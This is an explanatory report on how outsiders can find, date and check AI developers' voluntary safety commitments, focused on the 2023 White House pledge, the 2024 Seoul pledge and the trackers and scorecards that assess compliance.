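# Finding AI companies' safety commitments: published lists, third-party registries and change monitors

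## What makes a safety commitment findable

Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety, such as to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to give outside evaluators access to their work. A commitment is a developer's public statement that it will or won't do something related to safety. Discoverability is how easily an outsider can find a commitment, its current and past wording, and evidence on whether the developer kept it. An outsider is anyone without access to the company's internal records, such as a journalist, a legislator's aide, a customer or a researcher.

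Safety commitments need to be easy to find because most of them are voluntary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance and often lack any way to monitor it. Pressure to comply therefore comes largely from outsiders, who need to find both what a company promised and what it did in order to compare them.

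### Where commitments appear

Some commitments are joint pledges, in which several companies (the signatories) agree to one text and a government announces it. The White House obtained such a pledge in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

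Other commitments appear in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first voluntary frameworks to September 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy that month and describes it as the first policy of its kind.

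Laws now require some documents of this sort. The Decoder names three state transparency bills: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. As a result, a company can have two frameworks at once. By October 2026 Anthropic had a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments, meaning the company's own use of its models. Someone searching for "Anthropic's safety framework" could find either document.

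Finally, executives make single promises in essays, posts, testimony or interviews. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 12 September 2026) reported one that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in an essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised in a post on X that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Single promises are the hardest to track because they can appear on any site and in any format.

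### The questions an outsider has to answer

To find out what became of a promise, an outsider needs answers to seven questions:

- Does the commitment exist?
- Where is the text?
- Which version is in force?
- Whom does it bind?
- By when must they act?
- What would count as keeping it?
- Where is the evidence?

A gap at any one of these is enough to spoil the inquiry, even if all the other answers are good.

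Even establishing that a commitment exists takes work. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours screening three developers' public statements on governance alone. When AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI developers, announced its page of commitments, its author asked readers to report any that were missing. People are unlikely to notice when a company breaks a promise that nobody has collected, even if the promise was clearly worded.

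The text of even a well-known commitment can be hard to find. Trump posted the 2026 accord on Truth Social as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so a search for one name may miss pages that use the other. When Amodei (2026) referred to the accord that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he linked to a copy on a university website. Outsiders without the text have to rely on press summaries, which tend to omit qualifiers such as "as appropriate" that can determine whether a company has broken its commitment.

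Readers also need to know which version of a commitment they have found. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review which found that leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. According to thezvi, one of Calvin's complaints is that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. If Calvin's reading is right, someone with an earlier version would be looking for evidence on a promise that Anthropic no longer makes, while someone with only the third version would not know that a promise had been withdrawn.

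It can be hard to tell which companies a law or commitment binds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more, as Lawfare notes, so an outsider needs a company's accounts as well as the statute. Sources may also use different names for the same company. Among the signatories of the 2026 accord, Yeni Şafak lists xAI, while NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists SpaceXAI. When a promise appears in an executive's essay, it may be unclear whether the company is bound. Amodei published his promise on his personal website, but a month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) settled the question by describing it as something "we committed to".

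Readers need a due date to tell whether a promise is late and an end date to be sure that it still holds. The White House's 2023 pledge, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, states that companies intend their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A reader in 2026 has to judge whether a state law such as SB 53 counts as such a regulation, and careful readers could disagree.

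The 2026 accord leaves open much of what would count as keeping its promises. Companies agree to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to make sure test results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test. A signatory could therefore keep the pledge to the letter by hiring an evaluator, and the public might still not know whether the company's models behave as intended.

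Finally, the evidence that a company kept a promise may be published somewhere other than the promise itself. Amodei's essay is on his own site, whereas the follow-up of 15 October is on Anthropic's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, with the right to publish their assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This is good evidence compared with what is usually available, although so far it is the company's own account. It is also reasonably easy to trace because Anthropic linked back to the September essay, and in November Amodei linked forward to the follow-up. Altman made his matching promise in a social media post, and outsiders have no fixed place to look for what came of it.

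### Three explanations for missing evidence

Even with the right company, text and version, an outsider may find no evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, kept it without publishing anything about it, or published the evidence somewhere the outsider did not look. People often confuse these explanations.

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. This looks like a broken promise, though the three may have given access later. Politico reported directly that access had not been given, which is stronger evidence than a search that finds no record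 of it.

Companies can also have good reasons not to publish evidence. A company that describes in detail how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may help people steal them. Wang and colleagues add that, apart from one item on public reporting, the 2023 pledge did not commit its signatories to publishing such information.

A more common problem is that evidence is public but hard to find. Wang and colleagues report that companies often deprecate documents on their websites or bury them several layers deep. They searched by hand and with an automated search tool and reviewed hundreds of documents, but they still do not call their collection exhaustive. A score of 0 in their study means that they did not find sufficient documentation, either because the documents were inadequate or because they found none. They do not claim that a zero proves a company broke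 its promise.

The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. Broken promises call for penalties or public pressure. Unpublished evidence calls for a duty to publish it or an agreement to show it to someone trustworthy. Evidence that is published but hard to find calls for better lists, which outsiders can build without the companies' cooperation.

### Indexes, registries, ledgers, monitors and scorecards

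People use "tracker" for several different tools, so this report uses five terms to distinguish them. One of them depends on a snapshot, a dated saved copy of a page or document.

| Tool | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Index: a page that lists and links published documents without judging them | Which documents exist and where they are | Earlier wording, once a linked page changes; whether anyone kept a promise |
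| Registry: a collection kept by someone other than the developer, with a fixed form and identifier for each entry | The same facts about every entry, so that readers can compare and cite them | Changes since the last update; anything for which the form has no field |
| Ledger: a dated record that keeps old entries and adds every change as a new one | The history of a commitment, including its withdrawal | Promises that nobody entered; conduct that left no public trace |
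| Change monitor: a service that saves snapshots of a page at intervals and reports the differences | That the wording changed, and between which two dates | Pages not on its list; edits made and reversed between two visits; whether a change matters |
| Scorecard: an assessment that turns published evidence into marks on stated criteria | How the evidence measures up on a given date | Unpublished or unfound evidence; anything after the cut-off |

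Real projects mix these types. METR's page on safety policies contains analysis but also works as an index, because it names the companies that have published a framework. The study by Wang and colleagues is a scorecard with a cut-off date of 31 December 2024.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an entry in a public registry of AI laws and policy documents. It has a summary, a link to the official source and the full text, in the same layout as other entries. AGORA collected the text on 22 September 2024, and its editors warn that it may be out of date. The list of companies is out of date, since additional organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The registry's fixed format also causes a problem, because AGORA lists the pledge as "proposed"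 and "not yet enacted", which makes sense for a bill but not for a voluntary text that companies have already agreed to.

### One pledge, seven questions

It should be easy to check whether each signatory of the Seoul pledge kept its promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Two governments announced the pledge, so it clearly exists. The official landing page describes it in only one sentence, but AGORA reproduces the full text. The UK government lists two events in the pledge's history, its first publication on 21 May 2024 and the addition of organisations the following February. This suggests that the wording stayed the same, but confirming that requires a copy from before the update, such as AGORA's.

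The list of companies bound by the pledge depends on its date. AGORA's copy lists sixteen signatories. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts twenty and mentions NVIDIA, which is not among the sixteen; METR attributes the difference to four companies that joined later. The pledge covers only "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with less capable models could argue that it had none that required a framework.

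The pledge's deadline is "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", with no calendar date. The UK government wrote in its announcement at the close of the Seoul summit that developers would publish "ahead of" the event, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes them as publishing "at" it. For the original sixteen signatories, these wordings probably differ by no more than days. The problem is larger for later signatories because the official change note doesn't list when they joined. The landing page doesn't make clear how long each of them had to write a framework, or whether the same deadline applied to them.

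Deciding what counts as keeping the promise is harder still. On a lenient reading, any published document about severe risks is enough, while on a strict reading the framework has to cover what the pledge goes on to describe: thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, measures to stay below them, and a process for when a model crosses one, up to not developing or deploying it at all. Even the strict reading leaves gaps. Signatories are to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what that clause should mean in practice, which suggests that the wording does not settle it. Two outsiders could reach opposite verdicts from the same document, so anyone who gives a verdict has to state which reading they used.

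A published framework is itself evidence that a company kept its promise to publish one, but an outsider still has to establish when it appeared. The copy now on the company's website may be a later revision, so the outsider needs a dated announcement or a snapshot from before the summit. Signatories also promised to follow their frameworks, and publication doesn't show whether they have. The pledge calls for public transparency on implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Companies should share the more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. A signatory may therefore have shown its government the evidence an outsider is looking for, and have no duty under the pledge to publish it.

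## The 2023 White House commitments, scored from public documents

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary safety commitments. The text is short and public, and researchers have scored every signatory against it. The average score was 53.3%, which measures how much proof of compliance an outsider could find rather than the share of promises that companies kept.

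### Eight promises and sixteen signatories

Companies joined in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. That September the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

In the White House text, the companies commit to:

1. red-team their models, meaning that people inside and outside the company probe them for dangerous behaviour
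2. share information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
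8. support AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand AI

In its September announcement, the White House described the commitments more broadly than the full text does. It wrote that companies would test "their AI systems before their release", but the full text covers only models more powerful than the company's current best. The White House also wrote that users would have ways to know when "content is AI-generated", but the full text covers only audio and visual content. Someone who read only the announcement might look for watermarks in chatbot text, which the companies had not promised.

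The scope also changed between rounds. As Wang and colleagues explain, the July version applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples. The September version used each company's own best model as the baseline. This makes sense for companies behind the frontier, which might otherwise have had no models in scope. However, someone reading only the later text can't tell that the scope changed, and it is unclear whether the first seven companies agreed to the new wording.

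The White House created no mechanism to monitor implementation of the commitments or to inform the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. The sixth commitment requires reports on new models, but no company has to report on the pledge as a whole.

The change of president made the pledge's status harder to establish. As Donald Trump prepared to return to office, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies had explicitly said they would stick to it. Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but according to Wang and colleagues this did not undo the voluntary commitments, so the pledge seems to remain in force. The September announcement is now on an archived site, with a notice that the site is "frozen in time" and that some links may not work.

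### How the scoring worked

The commitments contain no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to write their own. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Each of the 16 companies got a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

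The researchers accepted only evidence that companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, arguing that this was fairer because companies could then control their scores by deciding what to publish. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the model that was the company's flagship on that date.

The researchers first collected documents by hand, including blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and model cards (documents that describe a model's uses and limits). For each of the 480 pairs, they then used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search service, for anything the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and they reviewed the pages that Perplexity linked to. Because the query excluded information from before 2023, this part of the search could miss a long-standing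 security programme that a company had described in 2021 and not mentioned since, although the manual search might still find it.

Two of the four authors scored every pair independently and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the other 117. The paper describes this as substantial agreement. About half of the final marks were ones, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. The result is therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The authors attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. An outsider scoring alone might not have noticed how many of the marks were debatable.

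Each indicator is an excerpt from the pledge, but some leave out words that matter. Under the fourth commitment, a company can either set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws or include AI systems in its existing bug bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made these options separate indicators, so a company that chose one scored only half. Adobe lost a mark for not establishing new bounties even though its existing programme covered Firefly, its image generator. Eight of the 16 companies did at least one, so the average for this commitment would rise from 34.4% to 50% if either were enough, as the pledge's wording suggests.

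The red-teaming indicator has a similar problem. The White House text lists risks that testers should consider "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", but the indicator omits that qualifier. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the mark.

### What the companies scored

Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues also give an average for each commitment:

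| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The watermarking score is high partly because companies that don't make audio or image models received the marks by default, since the commitment doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues count eight companies that make such models. If the other eight received all their marks by default, they account for 32 of the 59 marks for this commitment.

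The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. According to the paper, this is more likely because the pledge suited the first group's business than because that group had two extra months. The scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, even more closely. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average.

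Part of the forum members' lead comes from the scoring, since membership could earn a company two marks for sharing information. Two marks out of 30 are just under 7 percentage points, so they explain at most about a fifth of the gap.

### Why the model-weight figure is both 17% and 22.9%

Wang and colleagues report two different averages for model-weight security. The conference version gives 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, while the longer version gives 16.7% in the text and 23% in a chart.

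The difference comes from Palantir. In the appendix to the longer version, Wang and colleagues give the company all three marks by default because, to their knowledge, it is "not a frontier model developer". The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 marks (22.9%) with those three included and 8 (16.7%) without them. Both versions list Palantir among eleven companies that scored 0%, which is consistent only with the lower figure.

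The lower figure better reflects what companies have shown, because Palantir's marks don't rest on any evidence about its security. The default marks also affect the overall average, which would be 221 of 445, or just under 50%, without Palantir's three pairs and the 32 watermarking pairs that probably didn't apply.

Other numbers differ between versions. Microsoft's overall score is 83.3% in the text of the longer version and 73.3% in the conference version. The grid of individual marks supports 73.3%. Anyone who cites the study should name the version and preferably check the grid.

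Low scores for security are still informative because some companies published evidence. Anthropic described an insider risk programme, and OpenAI described a service that controls staff access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Nvidia received no marks. It sells related security services to clients, but Wang and colleagues found no clear statement that it uses them when training its own models, though it may well do so. The researchers accept that some secrecy is justified but argue that most companies could disclose more.

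### What a zero can mean

A zero means only that the scorers found no sufficient document. The company may have done nothing, acted without disclosing it, published a document the scorers missed, or published one they judged insufficient. The score therefore depends on a company's conduct, how much it discloses and how easily others can find its disclosures.

The published justifications help explain why a company scored zero. Of Adobe's 19 zeros, ten have the note "No relevant evidence found", while the other nine describe something the scorers found but did not accept. For example, Adobe red-teams Firefly internally, but it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Adobe would have to publish more detail to change a zero of this kind, whereas a better search might be enough where the scorers found nothing.

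Anthropic's zero for advancing privacy is worth checking again. The scorers found no relevant evidence for Anthropic, but they gave OpenAI credit on the same commitment for documenting how it reduces personal information in training data and in its models' output. If the search missed a comparable Anthropic page, finding it would have changed the score.

The search was incomplete partly because some documents were withdrawn or hard to find. Wang and colleagues add that companies often fail to summarise what they have done to meet their commitments. They praise a page on which Anthropic matched its actions to each of its commitments, though Anthropic later removed the 2023 commitments from it. The researchers have released their search scripts, sources and justifications so others can look for documents they missed.

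Missed evidence could make the average score too low. An average of 53.3% means that 256 of the 480 pairs scored one and 224 scored zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the zeros were practices that companies carried out but the search missed. The true rate would then be 312 out of 480, or 65%. If the share were half, the true rate would be 77%. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably differs between companies, so even the ranking could change.

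This calculation assumes that every score of 1 is correct, which is also doubtful. Meta received a 1 for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations. The paper points out that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but its scoring method gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also undermined them.

Outside sources sometimes contradict a score. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who has assessed developers for AI Lab Watch, as saying that companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments. The article gave the example of OpenAI's bug bounty, which it said excluded issues with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment, stating that it had expanded the bounty to include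 model issues. They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so a policy change after July 2024 doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. An outsider would need dated copies of the bounty's rules to settle it.

Transformer also relayed a whistleblower's account, first published in the Washington Post, that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming in the study. The scorers assessed a later model, o1, but would have excluded the whistleblower's account anyway because it did not come from the company.

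Some zeros are stronger evidence of a broken promise than others. Companies never promised to publish details of their security, so a zero for model weights may only mean that a company didn't disclose its protections. The sixth commitment, public reporting, is a promise to publish, so a company that published no safety evaluation for a model within scope broke it, even if it ran tests privately. Public reporting accounts for 40 of the 224 zeros, and the main doubts about those are whether the researchers missed a document and whether the model was in scope. Red-teaming falls between the two, because the White House text also commits companies to disclose their testing procedures in their reports.

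### Scorecards that ask the companies

When documents are missing, one option is to ask the companies. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with hers. Both found less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting than of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking.

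The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, covers more than the White House pledge and uses letter grades instead of ones and zeros. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. They relied largely on public material, supplemented by a survey the institute sent to companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

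Surveying a company can reveal practices it has never described publicly and lead reviewers to documents they would have missed. But the answers are the company's own claims, so reviewers have to decide how far to trust them.

Companies can also decline to answer the survey. Five of the nine returned it, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades overall. The grades alone don't show whether these three have weak safety practices or the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose users can build in their own safety controls. The reviewers' views also matter, since several are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk.

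According to Axios, the index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The White House study by Wang and colleagues was not designed to detect whether a company had rewritten its own promises, because it compared companies with a fixed text.

### The 2026 accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is a chance to see whether governments have learned from the 2023 pledge. Its text is public on Truth Social. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a single page and gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Other reports call it by one half of this title or the other.

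A social media post is a poor place to keep such a document permanently, because its owner can delete it and it has no obvious place for amendments or the names of companies that join later. The university copy that Amodei linked to is a useful backup if someone has checked it against the original. Business Standard reports that an executive order of the same day directed the government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where legally possible, so someone who searches official pages for AI commitments may miss newer documents.

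Publishing the accord is still better than keeping it private. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also from September, asked the administration to release a different document, its framework for reviewing frontier models. It argued that policymakers need full access to the framework while Congress works on AI regulation.

The accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge. Microsoft's chief executive and two Palantir executives attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times, although both companies had signed in 2023. The accord is voluntary, so it is not a regulation that would end the 2023 pledge. On this reading, Microsoft is still bound by the 2023 text alone and Google is bound by both.

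Under the accord, as Yeni Şafak describes it, an internal team checks each company's controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses them, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. The stated aim is to give the public, among others, more confidence in advanced AI, but none of these steps, as described, requires a company to publish anything. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but according to Hindustan Times, he did not name its members or explain how it would work.

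An outsider could still check whether each signatory has announced its auditor and its board committee. To find out whether the controls work, they would need the auditors' reports, or at least a summary. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. If the accord's signatories followed that advice, their first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

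## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the lists that track them

By METR's latest count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge have published the safety framework they promised. Four public records cover the pledge: the UK government's own page, METR's index of frameworks, a scorecard by a watchdog called the Midas Project, and an entry in the AGORA database. They give different numbers of signatories, and only METR's index and the scorecard show whether the companies complied.

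### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen original signatories had already signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Five of the Seoul text's eight numbered paragraphs cover managing risk, from assessing models to deciding what to do if a model crosses a danger threshold. One covers companies' accountability for doing this, and two cover transparency, including explaining how outsiders are involved in assessing the risks.

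Companies agreed to show how they had met their commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The framework is the main public evidence of whether they kept the rest of the pledge. It is also the easiest item to check, because it is the only one with a deadline.

In a less-noticed part of the text, the signatories also affirm eight existing "best practices", which closely match the eight White House commitments of 2023. The seven companies that had not signed the White House pledge therefore made similar promises in Seoul. Someone who saw that xAI was not among the White House signatories might wrongly conclude that it had never promised to report its models' limitations.

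The text also provides that companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs "may evolve", as long as the companies explain the changes and their reasons in public updates.

The list of signatories grew just before the deadline. On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) used an update to the UK government's document to report that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. The UK government's press release from May 2024 still gives the number as sixteen, which was correct at the time, so readers need a different official page for the current list.

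### Four records of one pledge

The UK government keeps the official text and list of signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an index that links to the companies' frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. AGORA is a database run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University.

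| Record | What an entry holds | Latest known date | What a reader can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government page | A one-sentence description, the official document and a short change log | 7 February 2025 | Whether any signatory published a framework |
| METR's index | The company, its framework's name, a link, and dates of publication and revision | 19 November 2026 | Whether the framework is adequate, or whether the company follows it |
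| Seoul Commitment Tracker, by The Midas Project | A letter grade for each company, with details | 19 February 2025 | How the four later signatories did |
| AGORA entry | A summary, subject tags, the full text and a link to the official source | 22 September 2024 | Who joined later, and whether anyone complied |

The UK page is the only official one of the four, but it has the least information about compliance. Adding a link beside each signatory's name would have taken little work, and outsiders would not have needed METR to compile the links.

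METR warns that its index "should not be considered an endorsement" of the documents' substance. The warning is useful because a company could otherwise cite its listing as a sign of approval. METR hopes that collecting the documents will make them easier to compare and criticize.

The Midas Project grades the documents. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F. It found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons. The grades cover only the original sixteen signatories, although the UK government had listed twenty by then, so readers who rely on the tracker will not learn that the other four signed. Grading those four would have been harsh, because their names had been public for only three days before the deadline.

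*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker in its account of the pledge. A small watchdog's assessment can become the standard reference when no government publishes a record of compliance.

AGORA's entry has a misleading "proposed" label and an outdated list of companies. It also attributes the pledge to "a private-sector company", and a second editor has not yet reviewed its summary. The entry is still useful as a copy of the pledge from before the 2025 update.

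### Who had published by the deadline, and who has since

METR dates its index to 8 February 2025, two days before the deadline. Its short description of the index lists eight companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The list follows the word "including", so there may be others.

An early copy of the index, which a search engine dates to 14 March 2025, lists eleven companies. The three that are not in the February description are Cohere, Magic and Naver. METR seems to order the list by date of first publication, with Anthropic at the top, and all three appear above Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. If so, they published before some of the companies in the February description, and the total at the deadline was probably eleven of the twenty signatories, or ten of the original sixteen.

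By December 2025 METR had added Nvidia, bringing the total to twelve companies. It named six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It mentioned IBM and Samsung separately because each had published something, but not a framework for severe risks.

On 20 November 2026, METR's *Common Elements* report still gave the total as twelve, but that version dated from December 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) as signatories without a published framework, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The index doesn't cover the other six companies. Twelve is the best available figure, but it could be too low if one of those six has published a framework since.

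The Future of Life Institute also tries to record whether companies have put their frameworks into practice. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) described xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" and Meta's implementation as unclear. The 2026 edition described Meta's framework as substantially implemented and xAI's as only in progress. Meta returned the institute's 2026 survey and xAI did not, so these changes may reflect the companies' reporting more than their actions.

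### How the count depends on the rule

Twelve signatories have published a framework for managing severe risks. Counts based on other reasonable criteria give different numbers.

The pledge is for a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR concluded that IBM's summary of its existing AI governance practices was not one, though those practices may well include useful safeguards. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other product. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and on-device models are usually much smaller. Samsung could argue that it had no model in scope, but in that case its document would not be the framework that the pledge describes either. METR was right to leave both companies out of its total and to explain why, since listing them only as "not published" would have hidden what they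 did publish.

xAI met the deadline with a document that METR's early index marked as a draft. METR counted it as published, while the Midas Project named xAI among the companies that had not fulfilled the pledge. The pledge doesn't say that a framework has to be final, so METR's decision follows its wording. The Midas Project's verdict fits the pledge's purpose better, because a draft may not commit the company to anything. Even the later version, which METR no longer marks as a draft, describes procedures that xAI "may utilize".

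A document's title is a poor guide to whether the company is bound by it. A rule against unfinished documents would also have affected OpenAI, whose framework had "Beta" in its title in METR's early index, though few people would say that OpenAI had no framework at the time.

A stricter rule would look at the contents. *Common Elements* checks the twelve frameworks for features that overlap with the pledge:

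- Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must take further precautions. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not.
- Nine have conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight have conditions for halting development.

Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six have not necessarily broken the pledge, which also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk or on how a model will be used.

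The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil at least one component, which also leaves six full successes. The match is a coincidence, because The Midas Project counted Meta among the ten, whereas Meta's framework has all three of the features above.

| Rule | Date | Companies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any published account of AI safety or governance practices, including IBM's and Samsung's | December 2025 | 14 of 20 |
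| A framework for severe risks | December 2025 | 12 of 20 |
| A framework for severe risks, including drafts | March 2025 | 11 of 20 |
| The same, without xAI's draft | March 2025 | 10 of 20 |
| The same, without xAI's draft or OpenAI's beta | March 2025 | 9 of 20 |
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development | December 2025 | 6 of 20 |
| Every component of the pledge, as the Midas Project judged it | February 2025 | 6 of 16 |

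Two publications from November 2025 show how easily the rule behind a count can get lost when someone repeats the number. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour their commitment. That figure is twenty minus METR's twelve, so it groups IBM and Samsung with companies that had published nothing of the kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least twelve companies that had "published or announced" a framework. This rule is looser than METR's, since a company could meet it by announcing a framework and never releasing it. A reader could easily miss the difference because the two totals agree.

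Even a framework with every feature may commit a company to little. Meta's framework from February 2025 limited some security protections to what was "commercially practicable". Under Google's framework from the same month, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. A company could follow either document exactly and still omit a protection readers expected.

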